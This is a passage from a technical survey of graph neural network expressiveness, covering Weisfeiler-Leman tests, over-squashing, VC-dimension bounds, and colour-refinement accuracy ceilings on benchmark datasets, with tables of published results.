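Depth 1 is enough for our example. The marked vertex starts with 1 and all others with 0, and each of three layers replaces every vertex's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The marked vertex ends with the number of closed walks of length 3 from it, which is 2 in a triangle and 0 in the six-vertex cycle.

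With suitable functions, networks of depth 1 can count the homomorphisms from every rooted pattern whose cycles all pass through the root. These patterns include cycles of every length, whereas the loopy test needs a larger $r$ for longer cycles. Soeteman and ten Cate prove that networks of depth $d$ separate no more than $(d+1)$-WL does. Networks of depth $n$ separate all graphs with at most $n$ vertices, but they must process about $n^n$ marked copies.

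### Outerplanar graphs

Depth 1 is enough to distinguish any two non-isomorphic outerplanar graphs, connected or not. The theorem of Coste and colleagues on graphs with one marked vertex implies that, among outerplanar graphs, the marked vertex's final colour determines its whole component. We can then count the components as we did for forests.

Coste and colleagues prove the same for (1,1)-WL, a test that marks each vertex in turn, runs colour refinement each time, and compares the resulting collections of colourings. An outerplanar graph with $n$ vertices has fewer than $2n$ edges, so the $n$ runs take $O(n^2\log n)$ time in total.

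The proof by Coste and colleagues uses the blocks of the marked graph, which are the largest possible connected parts that cannot be disconnected by removing one of their vertices. In an outerplanar graph with one marked vertex, either all vertices of a block have different colours, or the block has a mirror symmetry that preserves the colours and fixes the vertex nearest to the mark, as in the marked six-vertex cycle. They use this fact, which they also checked with the proof assistant Rocq, to rebuild the graph from the sizes of its cells and the numbers of neighbours between them.

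For forests, we built an isomorphism by repeatedly labelling two vertices of equal colour. That method fails here because, even in a marked outerplanar graph, vertices with the same colour are not always interchangeable. The guarantee is also narrower than the one for forests, because a marked outerplanar graph can have the same colours as a marked graph that is not outerplanar. 2-WL identifies all outerplanar graphs, so it also distinguishes them from graphs that are not outerplanar.

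### Planar graphs

Planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, include all grids, so their treewidth is unbounded. But *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Planar Graphs is at most 3* (Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer, 2017) proves that 3-WL identifies every planar graph. The best earlier result needed 14-WL.

The proof first reduces the problem to planar graphs that stay connected after we remove any two vertices. In all of these graphs except some that 2-WL identifies, we can mark two vertices so that colour refinement gives every vertex its own colour. Each mark raises the dimension by one, so the two marks raise it from 1 to 3.

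According to Coste and colleagues, whether 2-WL is already enough for planar graphs is a central open problem. Kiefer and Neuen showed in 2019 that 2-WL can find every pair of vertices whose removal disconnects a graph, so only planar graphs without such a pair, possibly with coloured edges, remain to be settled.

For graphs on other surfaces, Grohe and Kiefer (2019) prove an upper bound on the dimension that grows with the complexity of the surface, in *A Linear Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Graphs*. The bound is 7 for graphs that can be drawn on a torus without crossings. No fixed dimension is enough for all graphs.

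3-WL stores a colour for each of the $n^3$ triples of vertices, and *PlanE* (2023) notes that nobody had built a neural version of it. The paper instead presents a network for planar graphs based on the classical algorithms for planar isomorphism, the first of which was Hopcroft and Tarjan's. These algorithms split a graph into parts that stay connected when any two vertices are removed, then compare the parts. The network is complete on planar graphs and needs much less computation than 3-WL, but it works only on planar inputs.

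### What a wider guarantee costs

Some of these methods need too much memory for large graphs. COLLAB, a network of academic collaborations, has more than 235,000 vertices, so 2-WL would have to store over 55 billion pairs. Barceló and colleagues counted all their patterns at every vertex of this graph in less than three minutes, and each layer then took the same amount of computation as before.

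The loopy test takes little computation when a graph has few short cycles. Paolino and colleagues found 374,000 of the paths it uses for $r\leq5$ in 12,000 ZINC molecules, which have 598,000 edges in total. Their network took about 10 seconds per pass over the training data, compared with 329 seconds for a network with the power of 2-WL. However, if every vertex has $d$ neighbours, the test may have to process on the order of $d^{r+1}$ paths per vertex.

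Marking saves memory but not time. A network of depth $d$ needs to store only $(d+1)n$ vectors at once if it processes the marked copies one after another, but it still has to process about $n^d$ copies. Soeteman and ten Cate reduce the computation by running the network only on the vertices near the mark, which also reduces its distinguishing power.

More separating power can also make it harder to generalise. Soeteman and ten Cate tested this on strongly regular graphs, in which all vertices have the same degree and the number of common neighbours of two vertices depends only on whether they are adjacent. 2-WL cannot separate two such graphs if they have the same number of vertices, the same degree and the same common-neighbour counts. Each of four tasks consisted of ten such graphs in 30 random vertex orders, and the networks had to recognise the graph in orders they had not seen. Networks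 of depth 1 did no better than guessing, as expected from the theory, while networks of depth 2 succeeded.

Another network started with a different label on every vertex. It had enough information to separate all the graphs, but its labels depended on the vertex order, so it failed on new orders. The stronger network of depth 2 generalised in this test because its output does not depend on the order. Pattern counts do not depend on it either, but they can be too specific to the training graphs, so Barceló and colleagues recommend small patterns.

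## What do trained networks and real datasets show?

The theorem on forests guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Common message-passing networks fail to fit their training data on binary trees of depth 5, although we can write down a method that solves the task and fits in a network of their size. On most standard datasets, colour refinement separates nearly all graphs, so it rarely limits how well a network can fit the data. But a network that fits its training graphs may still do badly on new ones.

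### A matching task on binary trees

Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, designed a task in which a network must carry information from the leaves of a tree to its root. Each example is a complete binary tree of depth $r$, and each of its $2^r$ leaves has a letter and a unique number. The root also has a number, and the network must output the letter of the leaf with that number. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from tree to tree, and messages travel only towards the root.

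For each tree depth $r$, Alon and Yahav trained networks with $r+1$ layers and 32 coordinates per vertex on up to 32,000 trees. They measured accuracy on the training trees, so poor generalisation cannot explain the failures. GCN and GIN fitted the data perfectly up to depth 3, but GCN reached only 70% at depth 4. The graph attention network (GAT), which gives each neighbour's message a learned weight, and the gated graph neural network (GGNN), which filters incoming messages, both succeeded at depth 4. All four types failed at depth 5.

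Alon and Yahav attribute the extra level to how the networks combine messages at the root. GCN and GIN merge the messages from both branches before comparing them with the root's number, so one vector has to describe all the leaves. GAT can use the root's number to ignore the wrong branch, so each vector only has to describe half the leaves.

The number of leaves doubles with each level, but the size of the vector stays the same. Alon and Yahav call this over-squashing. They count the ways to place the letters on the leaves, treating two placements as the same if they differ only by swapping siblings. A vector of $d$ 32-bit numbers can distinguish all of them only if

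$$2^{32d}>\frac{(2^r)!}{2^{2^r-1}}.$$

With $d=32$, this allows depths up to 7. In practice, even networks with $d=512$ fitted the data only up to depth 7.

### Failure below the limit

By this formula, the root needs about 87 bits at depth 5, and 32 coordinates of 32 bits each hold 1,024, so lack of space cannot explain the failure at that depth. Fitting 32,000 particular trees could take even fewer bits than handling every possible tree.

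A network with sum aggregation could use its 32 coordinates as a table. The leaf numbered $i$ starts with its letter, coded as a number from 1 to 32, in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The root starts with 1,000 in the position of its own number and zeros elsewhere, and the other inner vertices start with all zeros. The inner vertices add up what they receive, so after five layers the root has the letters of all 32 leaves. The answer is the amount by which the entry in the position of the root's number exceeds 1,000. Training did not find this solution or an equivalent one.

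Distance does not explain the failure either. In a control experiment, Alon and Yahav attached a tree of depth 2 to a chain, so the information still had to travel 4 to 8 steps but came from only four leaves. All four types of network reached nearly 100% accuracy at every distance. Training therefore becomes harder as the root has to combine more information, well before the vectors are full.

Later experiments showed the same limits. In *A Generalization of ViT/MLP-Mixer to Graphs* (2022), standard message-passing networks failed to generalise from tree depth 4 onwards, while a network that exchanges information directly between distant patches of the graph worked up to depth 7. *Rewiring with Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) let each vertex receive information from vertices several steps away, and each additional step let the network solve trees one level deeper.

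Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Range Oversquashing*, corrected the idea that the problem arises only over long distances. Their task uses a star with $n$ source leaves and $n$ target leaves. Each target must output the label of the source with the same identifier, so all the information has to pass through the centre in two steps. They prove that the centre's vectors, taken over all $T$ layers, must have at least

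$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\geq\frac{n}{2b}\log_2\frac n2$$

coordinates of $b$ bits. For $n=200$ and $b=32$ this is only about 21, but networks with 256 and 1,024 coordinates per layer still lost accuracy as $n$ grew. Only GAT came close to solving the task at $n=200$, with about 90% accuracy at the larger size. A transformer that compares all pairs of vertices and ignores the edges reached 100%. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is learning to encode a large multiset in one vector without distorting it.

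They also separate this bottleneck from vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades along a long path. A network needs only a fixed number of coordinates to carry one label around a ring, but the gradients and the accuracy fall sharply as the ring grows. In the star task the gradients hardly shrink. Adding more central vertices does not help, because they all have the same colour and therefore the same vector.

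It is less clear how much over-squashing matters on real data. Alon and Yahav took tuned networks for QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, and connected every atom to all the others in the last layer. The error fell by 42% on average across six types of network, whereas doubling the number of coordinates in one of them reduced it by only 5.5%. At least 90% of the molecules had a diameter no larger than the usual number of layers, so most atoms could already receive information from the whole molecule. But the new layer also changes which functions are easy to learn, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. *Position* (2026) reports no consistent gain in accuracy from methods that reduce over-squashing, and questions whether over-squashing matters in practice.

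### Separation and overfitting

A network that can separate all training graphs can also memorise them. The VC dimension measures this ability as the largest number of graphs for which a class of networks can produce every possible assignment of two labels.

Since graphs with the same colours always get the same output, the VC dimension of networks with $L$ layers is at most the number of graphs that colour refinement can tell apart in $L$ rounds. *WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two numbers are equal for graphs of bounded size with labels from a finite set, if the layers can be as wide as necessary. A network reaches the bound by computing the colours and then using its readout to assign any desired output to each multiset of colours.

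On forests this number is as large as possible. For example, colour refinement separates all 823,065 trees with 20 vertices in ten rounds, so sufficiently wide networks with ten layers can produce all $2^{823065}$ labellings of these trees. Separating every tree does not prevent overfitting. If the labels are random, such a network can fit every training tree and still do no better than guessing on the others.

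Fixing a network's size limits its VC dimension. For ReLU networks with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers, Morris and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $LP\log(uP)$, where $u$ is the largest number of colours in any one graph. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) proves a bound for activations such as the sigmoid that grows with the square of the number of colours. The paper also notes an opposite effect, which is that a training set with more colours contains more distinct examples to learn from.

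*A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) proves that networks with one layer and one parameter can have infinite VC dimension if graphs may be arbitrarily large and weights arbitrarily precise. Limiting the precision makes the VC dimension finite. Morris and colleagues construct a family of two-layer networks whose weights have a number of bits proportional to $b$ and whose VC dimension is exactly $b$.

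They also trained networks with 64 coordinates per vertex. For each dataset, they compared the number of different colour multisets with the gap, in percentage points, between training and test accuracy.

| Layers | Mutagenicity: multisets | Gap | ENZYMES: multisets | Gap | MCF-7: multisets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,819 | 1.5 | 385 | 7.0 | 11,533 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 3,624 | 8.9 | 595 | 14.4 | 25,417 | under 0.1 |
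| 3 | 4,317 | 16.6 | 595 | 39.4 | 27,048 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4,317 | 16.4 | 595 | 37.1 | 27,059 | −0.1 |

Morris and colleagues conclude that the results largely confirm their theory. On Mutagenicity, the gap does stop growing when the number of multisets does. But on ENZYMES the gap more than doubles after the number of multisets stops growing, and on MCF-7 there is almost no gap even though there are many different multisets. The MCF-7 networks reached only about 92% on their training data, so they made little use of the available distinctions. More layers also mean more parameters, and this experiment cannot separate the effect of adding layers from the effect of adding parameters.

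Predictions can improve even as the gap grows. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of coordinates from 4 to 1,024 on ENZYMES, the gap grew from about 5 points to more than 45, but test accuracy rose from 25.3% to 54.3%.

In *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) describe the trade-off in general terms. The error on new graphs is at most the error of the best network in the class plus a term for the difficulty of finding that network from limited data. More separating power can reduce the first term but tends to increase the second. They caution that the known bounds are not tight and may not reflect how trained networks perform, since the bounds ignore training. In *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) add that the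 bounds are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions and architectures.

### How often colour refinement fails on standard datasets

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran colour refinement on 11 common datasets. Zopf counts a graph as identified if no non-isomorphic graph in the same dataset has the same colours. This is much weaker than identifying it among all graphs.

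Zopf also calculated the highest accuracy that any message-passing network could reach on each dataset. For graphs with the same colours, the best prediction is the most common class among them. The table gives all results as percentages. The first six datasets have vertex labels, and the last two columns show how the highest possible accuracy changes when we ignore those labels.

| Dataset | Graphs | Identified, 1 round | Identified, 3 rounds | Ceiling with labels, 3 rounds | Ceiling without labels, 1 round | Ceiling without labels, 3 rounds |
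|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 1,178 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 32.3 | 96.3 | 100 | 91.5 | 96.8 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 94.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 85.2 | 99.4 |
| NCI109 | 4,127 | 94.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 99.3 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | – | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | – | 88.6 | 88.6 |
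| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 100 | 100 | – | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| REDDIT-B | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |
| REDDIT-M-5K | 4,999 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |

The low ceilings for the two IMDB datasets come from duplicates. Only 42% of the graphs in IMDB-B and 19% of those in IMDB-M have no isomorphic copy in the dataset. Some isomorphic graphs have different class labels, so a stronger test could not raise these ceilings.

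A dataset can have a high ceiling and still be hard to learn. A graph counts as correctly classified, whatever its class, if no other graph has the same colours. If all graphs had different colours, the ceiling would therefore be 100% even for random classes. On DD, counting the vertex labels gives a ceiling of 100% without any message passing.

Zopf also trained one-layer networks to see how closely they could fit each dataset. On REDDIT-M-5K, GIN reached 57.3% and GCN 50.6%, although one round of colour refinement allows 100%. GAT reached 21.1%, about the same as guessing among the five classes. We would expect this from a network that takes weighted means when all vertices start with the same vector.

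Neither Zopf nor the larger study below reports how many of the graphs are acyclic. But the average sizes that Alon and Yahav list imply an average of at least 3.4 independent cycles per graph in NCI1, at least 1.6 in QM9 and more than 30 in ENZYMES. The theorem on forests therefore does not fully explain the high rates of identification.

### More datasets and added features

In *GRAPHTESTER*, Akbiyik, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) computed such ceilings for more than 40 datasets, with and without vertex and edge labels. Adding labels often raises the ceiling as much as running more rounds does. On Mutagenicity, the ceiling without labels rises from 84.3% after one round to 95.6% after three. With vertex labels, it is 98.1% after one round and 100% after three. On COX2_MD, more rounds do not raise the ceiling, which stays at 57.8% without labels and 90.1% with vertex labels, but edge labels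 raise it to 100%.

The smallest possible mean squared error calculated for the ZINC molecules without labels is 2.93 after one round and 0.025 after three. With vertex labels, it is zero to four decimal places after one round.

Their ceilings for IMDB-B and IMDB-M rise in round 2, to 89.6% and 63.9%. This conflicts with Zopf's result that one round separates all non-isomorphic graphs in these datasets, but the difference is small.

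Akbiyik and colleagues also found that, on ZINC, adding features based on eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix gave a better ceiling than adding features based on random walks. In an earlier study, however, the random-walk features had worked better in trained networks. On CIFAR10, whose graphs represent images, one round without any labels gives a ceiling of 100%, but the trained networks that Akbiyik and colleagues tested reached only about 72% to 73%. We can use the ceilings to rule out a method that separates too little, but not to predict which of the remaining methods will learn best.

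### Graphs chosen to defeat the test

Ordinary datasets contain few pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate, so they are poor tests of stronger networks. Akbiyik and colleagues therefore assembled 55,000 graphs, many of which are hard to distinguish. The table shows how many pairs each method fails to separate. We number the tests one lower than the paper does. The last three columns cover strongly regular graphs.

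| Method | All graphs, 6 vertices | All, 7 | All, 8 | Strongly regular, 16 | Strongly regular, 25 | Strongly regular, 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour refinement | 4 | 22 | 350 | 1 | 105 | 16,110 |
| 2-WL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 105 | 16,110 |
| 3-WL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour refinement with local transitivity | 0 | 0 | 21 | 1 | 105 | 16,110 |
| Colour refinement with 4-clique counts at edges | 4 | 18 | 247 | 0 | 0 | 309 |

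Three of the four six-vertex pairs are familiar: the six-vertex cycle and two triangles; the triangular prism and $K_{3,3}$; and the joined triangles and the grid. The fourth consists of the complements of the two graphs in the third. Because of these four pairs, colour refinement sorts the 156 six-vertex graphs into 152 groups. By the theorem of Morris and colleagues, the VC dimension on these graphs is therefore 152, and a test that distinguished all of them would raise it only to 156. With eight vertices, colour refinement fails on 350 of about 76 million pairs.

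The choice of graphs also determines which added features look useful. Local transitivity measures how many of a vertex's neighbours are adjacent to one another. It separates most of the small pairs but none of the strongly regular ones, where all vertices have the same value. Counts of 4-cliques do nearly the opposite. A network that succeeds on such a benchmark can separate graphs that colour refinement cannot, but ordinary tasks may not need this ability.

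### Reading a graph as a sequence

A network can also outperform GIN on real data without having more separating power. Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025), in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning*, use random depth-first searches to turn a graph into sequences of vertices, which they feed to a network designed for sequences. Each search keeps moving to unvisited neighbours and backtracks when there are none. The edges it follows form a tree that contains every vertex, so if the graph is itself a tree, one search covers all its edges.

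In a graph with cycles, each search misses some edges, but a few searches together usually cover them all. Ito and colleagues prove a bound on the number needed. For a molecule with 28 bonds and at most four bonds per atom, it implies that 22 searches are enough to cover every bond with probability at least 95%. If the searches cover every edge and the sequence network is powerful enough, the method can approximate any continuous invariant, including those that message passing cannot compute.

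They compared it with GIN and with networks that read random walks instead of searches. The table gives medians over five random data splits. The first four rows are molecular tasks, scored by how well the network ranks positive examples above negative ones (random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100). The last two rows are protein tasks, scored by accuracy.

| Task | GIN | 16 random walks | 1 random search | 16 random searches |
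|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTox | 59.7 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| SIDER | 66.5 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| BBBP | 75.3 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Tox21 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| Structural class | 68.0 | 59.0 | 62.2 | 77.0 |
| Enzyme mechanism | 57.4 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 59.5 |

The search networks differ from GIN in both separating power and architecture, so we can't tell which difference explains their better results. The walk networks are a better comparison. Ito and colleagues prove that, without added position codes, these networks separate exactly as much as message passing if they read all walks up to a sufficient length, and strictly less if the walks miss parts of the graph. The basic version in the table still beats GIN by 28 points on ClinTox, 11 on BBBP and 13 on Tox21. More separating power cannot explain this, so the sequence network must be easier to train or better suited to these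 tasks. The same walk network does worse than GIN on both protein tasks.
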